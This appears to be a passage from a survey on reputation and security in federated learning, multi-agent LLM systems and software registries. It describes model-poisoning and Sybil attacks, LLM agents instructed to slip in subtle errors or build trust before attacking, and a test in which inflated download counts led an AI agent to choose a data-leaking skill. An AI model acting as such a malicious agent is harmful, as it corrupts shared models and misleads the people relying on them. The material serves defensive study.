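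An attacker can also do damage with updates of ordinary size. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a model to read handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each holding examples of one digit. They then added malicious clients whose data labelled 1s as 7s. The model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one malicious client and 96.2% with two. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Only one honest client held any 1s, so two attackers outnumbered it even though most clients were honest.

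### The median and Krum

The simplest defence replaces the average of each parameter with the median or a trimmed mean. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed both rules. For each, part of the remaining error is roughly proportional to the share of malicious clients divided by the square root of the number of examples each client holds. This part shrinks when each client has more data, but not when more clients join and the malicious share stays the same.

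The median can also discard what honest clients have learned. Suppose three hospitals each treat a different disease, and their updates to three parameters are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average update is one third for every parameter, but the median is zero, so the model does not change.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. With n clients, at most f of them malicious, it gives each update the score

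s(i) = Σ ‖g_i − g_j‖²,

where the sum covers only the n − f − 2 updates closest to g_i. The server uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

The restriction to close neighbours prevents two colluding attackers from getting a malicious update selected. Suppose five honest clients send 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, one attacker sends 550 and another sends 100. The average of all seven is 100, so the second attacker's update has the smallest total squared distance to the others, and a rule that used all distances would select it. Krum adds up the squared distances to only the three nearest neighbours. The update of 100 then scores 23,765, while 9, 10 and 11 each score 6, so Krum selects one of those three.

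Krum's guarantee requires the number of clients, n, to exceed 2f + 2, where f is the number of attackers. It also requires honest updates to come from the same distribution and agree closely. With seven clients and two attackers, the typical distance between an honest update and the true one must be below about 14% of the true update's length. Clients with different data can easily violate this condition.

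A common variant, MultiKrum, averages several of the best-scoring updates. Engineers often preferred it to Krum even before *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that it was robust. But in Fung and colleagues' tests, MultiKrum did badly when each client held different data, even with the exact number of attackers as an input. The attackers' updates resembled one another more than the honest ones did, so MultiKrum removed honest clients.

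An attacker who knows the rule for combining updates can do even more damage. Cao and colleagues describe attacks that search for the malicious updates that will push the combined update furthest in the wrong direction under that rule. On one version of the digit task, such an attack raised the error rate of a model trained with the Krum rule from 10% to 90%.

### FoolsGold

FoolsGold, Fung and colleagues' own method, treats close similarity as a warning sign. Sybil identities working towards one goal tend to send similar updates, whereas honest clients with different data do not. The server adds up each client's past updates into a total H_i and compares the directions of these totals. Cosine similarity measures this as 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Each client's initial weight is

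α_i = 1 − max_j cos(H_i, H_j),

so it depends on the client's closest match. Before this step, a "pardoning" rule reduces a client's similarity to any other client that has an even closer match elsewhere, which protects honest clients that happen to resemble a Sybil identity. The server then divides all weights by the largest one and replaces each with

ln(α_i/(1 − α_i)) + 0.5,

limited to the range from 0 to 1.

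Suppose the most distinctive clients have a similarity of 0.2 to their closest match, so their initial weight is 0.8 and their final weight is 1. Two Sybil identities with a similarity of 0.95 get a weight of zero. But two honest hospitals with similar patients and a similarity of 0.8 would also get zero, and at 0.6 each would get 0.5. Pardoning does not help them, because each is the other's closest match. In practice, honest clients' updates may differ more than their data do, because each client trains on random samples. Fung and colleagues found that this randomness kept honest updates distinguishable even when clients drew their data from the same source.

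FoolsGold stopped an attack in which 990 Sybil identities faced ten honest clients. It was weakest against a single attacker, because no other attacker was sending similar updates, and in one such test it penalised an honest client for apparently colluding with the attacker. The main experiments compared only updates from the current round, so they provide little evidence about the value of keeping a history of updates.

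Two colluders can also disguise themselves if one adds a random vector to its update and the other subtracts it, which makes the updates look different but leaves their sum unchanged. The number of comparisons is another problem because it grows with the square of the number of clients, as *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out. With 10,000 clients, the server must compare about 50 million pairs. The server must also see every client's update, which rules out privacy methods that reveal only the total.

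### FLTrust

FLTrust gives the server some evidence of its own. The operator collects a small, clean "root dataset", often about 100 examples, and the server trains on it each round to produce its own update g_0. Each client's trust score is

t_i = max(0, cos(g_i, g_0)).

The server rescales every client's update to the length of its own, so nobody gains influence by sending large numbers, and takes the weighted average

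g = Σ t_i (‖g_0‖/‖g_i‖) g_i / Σ t_i.

A client whose update is 60 degrees from the server's has a trust score of 0.5, and a client whose update is 90 degrees or more away has no influence. The server leaves its own update out of the average because its 100 examples may represent the clients' data poorly.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, including against attackers who knew the aggregation rule and every client's update. With 40% to 60% of clients malicious, its models were still as accurate as those ordinary averaging produced without an attack. On the digit task, the error rate was 4% even when 60% of clients colluded, which neither the median nor Krum can withstand.

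This protection depends on the root dataset resembling the clients' data. The proof assumes that the server and all clients draw their examples from the same distribution, and in the experiments the method worked as long as the root dataset did not differ too much from the overall data. If the root dataset's 100 examples include no patients with a rare disease, a hospital that treats only such patients may send updates nearly at right angles to the server's. The server would then give that hospital a weight close to zero, even though the model lacks data on the disease.

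### Carrying reputation from round to round

FLTrust, Krum and the median treat each round separately. A client can therefore attack in one round and regain full influence in the next, or make a change every round that is too small to notice on its own. A reputation lets the server also use evidence from earlier rounds.

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) uses the beta formula with forgetting. After each round, the server records o = 1 if the client's update passed its checks and o = 0 if it failed, and updates the totals of good and bad outcomes:

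good ← 0.95 × good + o, and bad ← 0.95 × bad + (1 − o).

Both totals start at 1, and the client's reputation is the good total divided by the sum of the two. Each client has a separate reputation for each field, such as vision or language. A single failure lowers a reputation only slightly, whether it was an honest mistake or an attack. A client with a long perfect record still has a reputation of 0.95 after its first failure, and it takes 14 failures in a row to bring that below 0.5. Reputation should therefore add to the check on the current update instead of replacing it. For example, a server could multiply FLTrust's trust score by the client's reputation, so a trust score of 0.8 and a reputation of 0.5 would give a weight of 0.4.

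*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) shows this delay in a system that updates reputations with a moving average. In the test, a fifth of the clients began reversing their updates in round 10. The system took 15 to 20 rounds to identify them. By round 30, their reputations had fallen from 1 to below 0.3, while those of honest clients stayed above 0.85. Some attackers partly recovered their reputations around rounds 40 to 50 by temporarily sending honest updates, but the moving average kept their weights low. Reversing updates is one of the easier attacks to detect because the reversed updates point directly away from the honest ones.

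*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder attack, statistical mimicry. The attacker mixes its honest update with artificial data and a small drift that always points the same way, so that no single round looks suspicious. FLARE bases each client's reputation on how consistently the client performs, how unusual its updates are, and how its behaviour changes over time. The server gives trusted clients full weight and suspicious ones partial weight, and it excludes the rest. It sets stricter thresholds when it has recently detected attacks.

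In tests on three image datasets with 100 clients, 5% to 30% of them malicious, FLARE improved robustness by up to 16% over other defences and kept the model's convergence within 30% of its level without an attack. These are the developers' best-case figures against their own attack and several older ones, so they are not strong evidence of how well FLARE would resist an attack designed specifically to defeat it.

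### Honest clients with unusual data

FLARE gives suspicious clients partial weight largely to protect honest clients with rare data, whose updates look like outliers. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) found that defences based on the updates alone mistake such clients for attackers, which lowers the model's accuracy. The model loses accuracy mostly for the people the rare data describe, so a small average drop can hide a large drop for them.

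A reputation score can make false alarms more harmful by turning them into a bad record. If the server averages the results of its checks, a client's reputation approaches the share of rounds it passes. Suppose the checks catch a careful attacker in 15% of rounds but wrongly flag an honest hospital with rare patients in 20%. The attacker's reputation approaches 0.85 and the hospital's approaches 0.80, and more rounds make this wrong ranking more stable.

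*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) found a similar failure in simulations that converted the error rates of several defences into reputations. When clients' data differed, attackers who had planted a hidden backdoor still had reputations of up to about 0.85 under AutoDFL, an earlier system. Stronger defences separated attackers from honest clients well. The quality of the check in each round therefore matters more than the formula that combines the results across rounds.

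A server can partly avoid the problem by seeking evidence that does not depend on how typical a client's data are. Sentinel, the system in the 2025 paper on remote attestation, uses evidence from the client's device about how it carried out the training. In all the paper's tests, Sentinel reduced the success of targeted attacks to zero, and it was the most accurate system under untargeted attacks. Alternatively, an operator that knows which rare cases are missing from FLTrust's root dataset can add examples of them.

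### Credibility scores in teams of language models

Teams of language models face a similar problem when several agents answer the same question and a coordinator combines their answers. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a credibility score that starts at 0.5. After each question, a judge rates the team's answer with a reward r between −1 and 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The new score is

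old score × (1 + η × contribution × r),

where η sets the speed of learning. If η is 0.1, an agent that contributed 0.4 to a completely wrong answer drops from 0.5 to 0.48.

When agents don't communicate, the system can measure each agent's contribution with a Shapley value, which is the average change in reward from adding that agent's answer to each possible subset of the others' answers. When agents talk to one another, this takes too much computation because each subset would need a new conversation. In that case, a language model estimates the contributions from the original conversation.

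Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly tested teams of five agents, three of which had instructions to introduce subtle errors. Adding credibility scores to the coordinator improved accuracy in nearly all combinations of model, task and communication pattern. With Qwen2.5 agents on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 65% to 75.5%. In one combination, accuracy fell by seven percentage points.

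A plain majority vote beat credibility scores on GSM8K, even though most of the agents were malicious. The malicious agents sometimes switched to the correct answer during discussion, either because honest agents persuaded them or to avoid detection. Real attackers may be harder to persuade.

The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a much smaller judge reduced the Qwen2.5 team's accuracy on GSM8K by 54%. Even GPT-4o mini graded poorly on a sample of 50 programming problems, where teams with credibility scores solved 12% to 16% and a single agent solved 32% before any discussion. A better judge might fix this, but Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that it might then be simpler to have the judge do the task itself.

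### MiniRep

Because a credibility score changes only after the team has answered, an agent can build up a high score and then use it to make a wrong answer win. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten agents finding the centre of a circle, which is (3, −1). Three malicious agents answer (3, 1) and the other seven answer correctly. If the three have earned weights of 0.9 each and the others 0.35 each, the wrong answer wins by 2.7 to 2.45.

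MiniRep's first remedy is to check the current answers before combining them. A small language model with 1.5 billion parameters estimates whether each answer is correct, and the system combines this estimate with how widely the other agents agree. A second, much smaller model looks for signs of manipulation, such as instructions to the other agents or false claims of consensus. MiniRep then adjusts the weight an agent has earned from past tasks to

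past weight × exp(3(q − m) − 8r) × penalties,

where q is the answer's estimated quality, m the median quality and r the estimated risk. An answer of median quality with no sign of risk keeps its past weight. If MiniRep blocks an answer as suspicious, r is at least 0.9 and a further penalty multiplies the weight by 0.01. The agent then has less than a hundred-thousandth of its past weight, however good its record.

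The second remedy limits the influence of agents that run on the same model, since they are likely to make the same mistakes. If the highest weight in a group of k such agents is p, their total cannot exceed

p × (1 + 0.15(√k − 1)).

Three equally weighted agents running the same model together count as 1.11 agents, and 100 would count as 2.35. An attacker therefore gains little by copying an agent, but honest agents that share the best model also lose influence.

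MiniRep also keeps separate records of quality and suspicious behaviour, so good answers cannot simply cancel out a warning. The long-term quality record changes slowly, while the recent quality record falls faster than it recovers. When MiniRep flags an answer, it restricts the agent for at least three tasks. Older suspicion fades faster once the agent has given several acceptable answers in a row. An answer the system can't read has no weight in that task but doesn't count as suspicious.

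### MiniRep under attack

Zhang and colleagues tested ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks from each of three datasets: competition mathematics (MATH), emotion labelling (GoEmotions) and programming (HumanEval Pro). They used seven attacks. In three, the attackers coordinated their wrong answers. In two, they behaved honestly for the first 30 tasks before attacking. In the last two, they made small changes to an honest answer, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. Combining the attacks with four mixtures of strong and weak models and four choices of malicious agents gave 112 attack conditions per dataset.

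The table compares MiniRep's average scores with those of the best of seven other methods, which included majority voting, EigenTrust and the beta formula. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| GoEmotions, exact answers | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
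| GoEmotions, partial credit | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |
| HumanEval Pro | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |

MiniRep's clear advantage is on MATH, where it beat every other method in 84 of the 112 conditions. Without an attack, it scored slightly below the best alternative on HumanEval Pro and on GoEmotions with partial credit. It also had no advantage on MATH when all the agents used weak models, probably because there were few correct answers to choose from. In that setting, it scored 35.71% under attack, compared with 36.04% for the beta formula.

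Most of MiniRep's advantage on MATH seems to come from choosing better answers in general, not from resisting attackers. It led by 7.5 percentage points without an attack and by about the same margin with one. Attacks lowered its score by 4.8 points on average, compared with 0.9 for the beta formula, which started much lower.

MiniRep's detection results support this reading. On MATH, it flagged only about 35% of malicious answers and 9% to 10% of the others. On HumanEval Pro, it flagged about 10% of malicious answers and 5% of the others. If 30% of answers are malicious, slightly more than half of the HumanEval Pro flags are given to agents that did nothing wrong. Each flag restricts the agent for several tasks.

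The comparison also gives MiniRep an advantage unrelated to reputation. All the methods that keep records receive the small model's quality estimates after each task, but only MiniRep uses them to check answers before choosing one. Zhang and colleagues did not test MiniRep without this check, or the check without reputations, so the results do not show how much the reputations contribute.

The experiments also did not include any debate. Every method replayed the same stored answers, and agents could not read and revise them, so no attacker could persuade an honest agent. Agents kept the same names throughout, and the attackers did not try to fool the models that check answers. MiniRep also had an accurate list of which agents shared a model. In an open network, an operator could falsely register ten copies of one model as ten different models, and the cap on shared models would not apply.

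## Why a good reputation does not show that something is safe

MiniRep keeps an agent's good answers from cancelling out its suspicious ones. A registry has to decide whether to do the same for tools, so that good reports from users cannot offset a warning that a tool is dangerous. The argument for keeping the two apart has four premises:

1. Reputation describes how a subject has usually behaved, whereas a security decision concerns the worst thing the subject may do now.
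2. An average lets many good reports hide one grave warning.
3. Popularity is cheap to fake.
4. A truly good name is worth stealing.

If these premises hold, a registry should not treat a good reputation as a reason to skip a security check or disregard a warning. The first two apply even when every report is honest.

### Usual conduct and the worst case

A success rate is a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a tool saves $2 each time someone uses it, but in one use in 100,000 it leaks a payment key, which costs $500,000. Leaks then cost an average of $5 per use, more than the $2 saved, so the tool is not worth using. Yet its first 10,000 uses have a 90% chance of all going well, which would give it a beta score of 0.9999. A registry would need about 300,000 uses without a leak to be 95% confident that the true leak rate is below one in 100,000.

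That calculation assumes leaks happen at random. The maker of a malicious tool can choose when it does harm and make it work well otherwise, so good reports are almost no evidence against malice. Suppose 1% of tools secretly steal data but do their jobs as well as harmless tools, and a user notices the theft once in 1,000 uses. After 100 good reports, the chance that a tool steals data has fallen only from 1% to 0.9%. If a scanner that catches 90% of data-stealing tools and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones then flags this tool, the chance rises to 45%, compared with 48% without the good reports.

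Real malware can be hard for users to notice. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package on npm, a registry where developers share JavaScript code. The package imitated a real data-indexing utility. It did nothing suspicious during installation, when many scanners check for malware. The malicious code ran only when a developer's application used the package, and it deleted its traces afterwards. A developer who noticed nothing could honestly have reported a good experience.

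### One warning among many good reports

In the running example, the home registry weighted its sources and got totals of 100 good and 13 bad uses, which gave the tool a score of 101/115, or 0.878. Suppose a security analyst whom the registry fully trusts now reports that the tool contains malware. If the registry enters this as one bad report at full weight, the score falls only to 101/116, or 0.871, which is still far above a listing threshold of 0.7.

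In general, one more bad report lowers a beta score by

score/(r + s + 3),

where r and s are the good and bad totals before the report arrives. The effect of a warning therefore shrinks as the record grows.

| Good and bad uses | Score | Score after one warning | Warnings needed to fall below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.917 | 0.846 | 4 |
| 100 and 13 | 0.878 | 0.871 | 30 |
| 10,000 and 0 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 4,286 |

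Warnings change the scores of the most heavily used tools least, although those tools could spread malware to the most people. Giving warnings extra weight does not solve this. If each warning counted as 30 bad reports, a single warning would remove the tool in the running example, but the tool with 10,000 good uses would still score 0.997. A single false alarm would also cut the score of the tool with ten good uses to 0.26, so slander would be very effective against newcomers.

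Other scoring rules also handle a lone warning poorly. The median and the trimmed mean discount it even if it is true, and with a forgetting factor, a few good uses soon raise the score again. Ranking by the lowest of several sub-scores, as Prost does, would avoid diluting the warning if one sub-score covered only security, because the security evidence would stay separate until the last step.

A malware finding differs from a very low rating because it is a claim about what the tool contains. The registry can check that claim by examining the tool, but another hundred satisfied users would not help to settle it.

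### Faking popularity

Many registries display download counts, and both people and programs use them to judge whether a tool is sound. ClawHub is a public registry of skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an AI agent called OpenClaw. ClawHub ranks skills with more downloads higher in its search results. In early 2026 the security company Silverfort found a flaw that let anyone raise a skill's download count without limit.

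Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a test in which the company's researchers published a skill that offered to manage email and calendars but also sent the researchers each user's name and network domain. They then inflated its download count until it ranked first in its category. Over the next six days, the skill ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies. The researchers also asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. It picked theirs, explaining that the skill had the highest score. That score depends partly on downloads.

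Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March 2026, and ClawHub's developers fixed it within a day. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, also showed in early 2026 that download counts on ClawHub could be inflated. Silverfort's test showed that a false count could put an unknown skill at the top of the list and that an agent could be as easy to mislead as a person. The test had no comparison skill with an honest count, so it does not show how many of the 3,900 runs the inflation caused, and one user may account for many runs.

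Even a count without such a flaw does not measure how many users are satisfied. npm's *numeric precision matters* calls the registry's download figures "naïve by design". These figures include downloads by automated build servers, mirrors that copy the registry, and robots that analyse every package. In *Download pumping*, researchers at the security company Tenable report raising a test package's count to 17,000 in about an hour with an ordinary office laptop. They also found that packages with features that interest security scanners drew about 17% more automated downloads than plain ones, so a suspicious-looking package can appear slightly more popular.

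Attackers have used inflated counts to spread real malware:

- In April 2025, Safety's *Russian Hackers Manipulate npm to Make Realistic Packages* (2025) reported ten npm packages that carried Windows malware and appeared to have millions of downloads.
- A package called ambar-src had more than 30,000 downloads before its makers added malicious code, according to Tenable.
- The security company JFrog spent six months tracking two dozen npm packages that posed as mathematics and finance libraries. *Reputation Radar #12* (2026) relates that they showed more than 370 million downloads, almost all of which the operators had generated automatically. It places indexed-btree in the same batch.

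These cases show that an attacker can afford to fake a high download count, but not what share of popular packages have false counts. A fake download costs almost nothing, whereas an attacker in Anduin's payment network has to spend money at other people's services to gain rank.

### Stealing a good name

An attacker who takes over a popular package inherits its reputation, along with users who may install its updates automatically. Raj (2026) reports that on 4 August 2026, malicious versions of three npm packages with more than 500 million combined weekly downloads began stealing credentials from machines that installed them. The first malicious versions had valid signatures because the attackers had altered the code before the project's own publishing system packaged and released it. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes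 another hijacked package with valid proof of origin. The proof correctly identified where the package came from but could not show that its contents were harmless.

An attacker who takes over one publisher's account can also use it to take over others. In a campaign called ChainDrop, Microsoft found evidence that the attackers had started with credentials stolen from maintainers. Their malware then searched infected machines for more publishing accounts and used them to release infected versions of other packages. If a relying party trusts ten well-known publishers, one attack may therefore compromise several of them.

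Databricks, a data and AI company, examined roughly 5,400 malicious npm packages published from December 2025 to October 2026, and required a second source, such as a public advisory or an analyst's review, to support each finding. According to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*, hijacked legitimate packages made up 7% of the total but more than 99% of the download exposure. On average, a hijacked package had at least 1,300 times the exposure of one created by attackers. Most of the hijackers used a legitimate account and left the ownership records unchanged, so checking only who owned the name would not have detected these hijacks.

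Download exposure is based on each package's monthly downloads at the time Databricks scanned it. It is a reasonable guide to how far a malicious release could spread, but it does not count infected machines. A month's downloads can include clean versions, and some downloads come from bots. Developers who had pinned their software to an older version would not have received the malicious one, which may have been available for only part of the month. The measure also does not show how much damage each infection did.

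Databricks studied only packages already found to be malicious, so the 99% figure does not show what proportion of popular packages are safe, or that popular packages are more likely to be malicious. The hijackings were concentrated in three waves in May, June and August, with only a few a month at other times. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026), which covers January to May, found that account takeovers were becoming more frequent but were not the only risk. A relying party that avoided obscure packages would have excluded most of the malicious ones in the Databricks study but kept nearly all the exposure.

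### The case for a security record

The opposing view is that reputation is useful evidence about security, particularly because direct checks miss so much. *Anatomy of a Deception* (Cohen, 2026) examines a malicious ClawHub skill that was downloaded more than 5,000 times in 19 days. One outside scanner cleared it, and ClawHub's own scanner rated it only a medium risk, because neither had read the part containing the malicious command. Since a clean scan does not show that a skill is safe either, a relying party might reasonably want to know what else the publisher has done.

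*ARMS* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would give open-source maintainers this kind of evidence. When a stranger offers code, maintainers can test whether it works, but they have no practical test that shows it is secure. Kalu and colleagues argue that a contributor's record is most useful for judging qualities that are hard to test directly. Their system would score this record on seven signals. Two concern the contributor's own work, including how many vulnerabilities it introduced and how quickly the contributor fixed them. The other five concern precautions in projects the contributor controls, such as automatic code scanning and protection against unauthorised changes.

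One version of the score is a weighted sum,

R = Σ α_s × Score_s,

where Score_s is the contributor's result on signal s, from 0 to 1, and α_s is that signal's importance. The system would then adjust R for how long the contributor has been active and how well connected they are, and compare the result with other contributors'.

ARMS would advise maintainers on how to review code, but they would still decide whether to accept it. A contributor with little history would get extra checks, and missing information would count as unknown, not bad. If a contributor to an important project had a low score, two people might review the code. A high score would bring a faster review under the project's normal rules. This is a much more limited use of reputation than treating code as safe because of who wrote it, and a security record is better evidence for it than a download count.

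A good track record is probably better evidence that a contributor is careful than that they are not malicious. Kalu and colleagues discuss the case of XZ Utils, a compression tool. An attacker gained trust through useful contributions to it, became a co-maintainer and planted a backdoor that was discovered in March 2024. The attacker had opened an account in January 2021 and joined the project that October with little public history, so ARMS, the reputation system Kalu and colleagues propose, would have given a low score at the start. But they do not work out what the score would have been after two more years of apparently good work. They accept that no reputation system is effective against an insider who deliberately builds trust over time, though they note that such attacks require a lot of resources.

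ARMS also leaves stolen accounts out of scope, so it offers no protection against the hijackings that dominate the Databricks figures. In 2018 attackers stole the credentials of a maintainer of ESLint, a widely used code checker, and published malicious package updates. Users could not have predicted the attack from the maintainer's good record.

If ARMS gives all seven signals equal weight, a contributor who scores 1 on six of them and 0 on the seventh still gets 0.86, so the dilution problem also occurs within the security score. ARMS would also give more weight to work on widely used projects, with use measured by downloads, stars and copies of the code, some of which are easy to fake. Kalu and colleagues list other formulas, including rules with minimum requirements, and plan to compare them on past incidents, but they have not yet tested whether any version predicts security failures.

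They add that a record for an AI agent would have to apply to a particular version and show whether anyone has withdrawn it, because agents change quickly and other agents may call them automatically.

### Deciding what to inspect first

A registry that cannot inspect every release at once can still use reputation to help decide which to inspect first. The order should depend on both the chance that a release is malicious and the number of people it would reach. Suppose a new tool from an unknown maker has a 1% chance of being malicious and 100 users, while an update to a well-known tool has a 0.01% chance and a million users. The expected number of people exposed is 1 for the new tool and 100 for the update, so the registry should inspect the update first, even though it is 100 times less likely to be malicious. A rule that cleared releases based on reputation alone would let the update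 through without inspection.

A good record is thus some evidence that a release is harmless, but the popularity that comes with it means a mistake can do more harm. In the Databricks results, installation scripts were new or different in 78% of hijacked versions, compared with 4% of the packages that attackers had created. A change of this kind in a popular package therefore deserves inspection, however good the package's history is. Many harmless updates also change these scripts, so the change alone does not show that a release is malicious.

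Using popularity to prioritize inspections also makes faking it less useful to an attacker. Inflating a download count helps malware avoid scrutiny if the registry treats a high count as clearance, but gets it inspected sooner if the registry inspects popular packages first. An attacker could still create many harmless packages and inflate their download counts to waste inspectors' time, so the registry would need to reserve some capacity for inspecting randomly chosen releases.

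## Running security warnings as a separate channel

If a registry does not let good ratings offset a malware finding, it needs separate rules for security warnings. The rules must specify who may issue a warning, what evidence it must include, what happens to the tool, how long the warning lasts and how the tool's maker can contest it.

### Who may warn, and on what evidence

Anyone can send a registry a tip, but an automatic block gives whoever triggers it power over the tool's maker. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) limits this power with an order of authority. A human operator ranks above a guardrail (a program that screens agents' output), which ranks above the agent it monitors. A quarantined agent therefore cannot clear itself by reporting that it is healthy, and a guardrail cannot lift a quarantine that an operator imposed.

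Organisations in a federation have no common operator, and as Reid and colleagues point out, none can act unilaterally across the whole system. The members must therefore agree on whose warnings count. AEGIS, a project that writes specifications for governing AI agents across organisations, sorts members into trust classes. Under the AEGIS Initiative's *RFC-0018* (2026), a draft on certifying that agents comply with rules such as the EU AI Act, another member's alert cancels an agent's certificate only if it reports high severity and the sender belongs to a sufficiently trusted class. A warning's effect therefore still depends on the sender's reputation, but not on the accused agent's.

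The AEGIS Initiative's *RFC-0004* (2026), which defines the messages that members exchange, requires a risk signal to specify its category, its severity, the sender's confidence from 0 to 1, whether the risk is rising, and where to find the evidence. Severity and confidence need separate fields because a possible key theft and a certain but minor flaw call for different responses. A warning about a tool should also include the exact version and enough detail for someone else to repeat the check, such as which file contains the malicious command. The registry needs to trust the sender less when a warning is easier to verify.

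### Blocking, pausing and inspecting

A warning can block a tool, pause it while someone checks, or prompt an inspection while the tool stays available. Notes from FediForum (2026) describe a similar distinction in FIRES, a system for sharing moderation decisions between social network servers. An advisory is a server's report of something observed, a recommendation is a request for others to act, and an advisory can later become a recommendation.

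In the sequence Gosmar and colleagues describe, the program that detects a threat only marks the agent "under review" and gives a short reason. A coordinator compares this alert with others, may question the agent, and then decides whether to quarantine it, restrict it to a sealed environment or clear it. If the detector goes offline, the coordinator should treat that as a problem too, perhaps by restricting the agents the detector was watching, because the lack of alerts would otherwise look the same as a clean result.

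AEGIS's *Article VIII — Collective Defense* makes warnings from other organisations advisory, so those organisations cannot overrule a local decision. Warnings from highly trusted publishers enter the local system automatically, while those from less trusted publishers wait for an operator to review them.

### Expiry and appeal

A finding that version 2 of a tool contains malware can stay in force indefinitely because the code of version 2 will not change, but version 3 needs its own inspection. A warning about a stolen key should last until the owner replaces it. A pause based on one unconfirmed report should end on a fixed date unless an inspector confirms the report. A forgetting factor suits none of these cases, since malware stays in a file even when a month passes without new incidents.

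The appeal rules in *RFC-0018* favour accusers. A member with a high enough trust class can dispute another agent's certificate. The issuer has 14 days to respond, and the case can then go to a central body for up to 30 more days. Frivolous disputes lower the accuser's trust score. The procedure doesn't cover objections to a certificate's cancellation, so an agent that loses its certificate because of a false alert must apply again. By default, the new application must cover at least 30 days of records, with no high-severity alert in that period or the week before it. One false alert that stays on record can therefore keep an honest agent uncertified for at least 37 days.

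A false accusation may also spread faster than its correction, because cancellations travel ahead of other messages while new certificates travel at ordinary priority. The draft aims for 95% of cancellations to reach users within a minute.

Outdated copies of an agent's status can cause a further delay. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for AI agents, notes that news of a suspension may pass through several systems that store copies. It therefore recommends that an answer about an agent's status give its source, when that source observed the status and how fresh the answer is. The proposal also distinguishes restoring a suspended credential from issuing a new one, whereas under RFC-0018 a wrongly accused agent gets only a new certificate, with no link to its earlier ones.

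### Weighted sum, minimum and veto

The registry must also decide how a warning affects the tool's score. In the running example, the tool has a weighted reputation score of 0.878, and the home registry lists tools that score at least 0.7. Suppose the registry adds a security score, where 1 means no warning and 0 means confirmed malware. The weighted sum in the table weights reputation at 80% and security at 20%.

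| Security finding | Weighted sum | Minimum | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning (1) | 0.902 | 0.878 | Listed at 0.878 |
| Mild suspicion (0.8) | 0.862 | 0.800 | Listed at 0.878 and inspected |
| Confirmed malware (0) | 0.702 | 0 | Blocked |

Under the weighted sum, the registry would list a tool with confirmed malware, because a failed scan can't lower a tool's score by more than the security weight. Raising that weight to 0.31 would exclude every tool with confirmed malware. But a clean scan would then add 0.31 to a tool's score, so a tool with a reputation of only 0.57 would pass.

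The minimum and the veto both stop the malware but treat mild suspicion differently. The minimum requires the security and reputation scores to be on comparable scales, so someone must decide whether a 0.8 in one is as good as a 0.8 in the other. It also lowers the tool's score before anyone has checked the suspicion. A veto leaves the reputation score alone and needs only a yes-or-no finding, but the registry must define which findings are serious enough to trigger it.

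### The change in AEGIS

AEGIS moved from a weighted sum with exceptions to a strict veto in nine days. Its documents are one project's specification and include no tests of either design. The AEGIS (2026) trust model dated 6 March combines identity, past reliability, reports from other members of the federation, and cryptographic proof. In its worked example, a user scores 0.87, made up of 0.24 for identity, 0.38 for reliability, 0.17 for the other members' reports and 0.08 for proof.

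If the other members' reports were as bad as possible, the third component would fall to zero and the score to 0.70, which is still on the edge of the "high trust" band. But a separate rule revokes trust immediately if another member sends a high-confidence alert. The user's score drops to zero, the system denies all pending requests, and only manual action can restore access. The trust model does not define "high confidence", even though an alert just below that level can lower the score by at most 0.17 points and one just above it lowers the score to zero.

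*RFC-0004*, revised on 15 March after criticism from an outside reviewer, rejects using a combined score to decide whether an agent may act. Threat detection now produces only a block or a pass and has no access to the agent's reputation. Reputation determines how much autonomy the agent gets and how quickly it receives approvals. The AEGIS Initiative argues that a combined score, however carefully designers tune it, lets a good record soften a security check. It also considers a written policy against overriding blocks insufficient and requires software that prevents the reputation system from changing a security decision.

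How a blocked agent can return depends on the kind of block. An agent that broke a policy can return after fixing the problem, one with an unusual pattern of behaviour needs an operator's review, and one that failed an identity check must register again. The AEGIS Initiative accepts that two separate systems are harder to build than one. It has not settled how to treat an agent with no detections, which may have behaved well for a year or may have no history.

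### The ERC-8259 threat registry

*ERC-8259*, a draft standard for Ethereum, keeps a reputation score from 0 to 1,000 and a separate registry of threats, with levels from 0 (benign) to 4 (confirmed malicious). A program on the blockchain can check both before dealing with an agent. The program allows an agent with a reputation above 700 and a threat level of at most 1, and restricts one with a reputation between 300 and 700. It rejects an agent with a reputation below 300 or a threat level of 3 or more, so even a perfect reputation cannot offset an attempted exploit.

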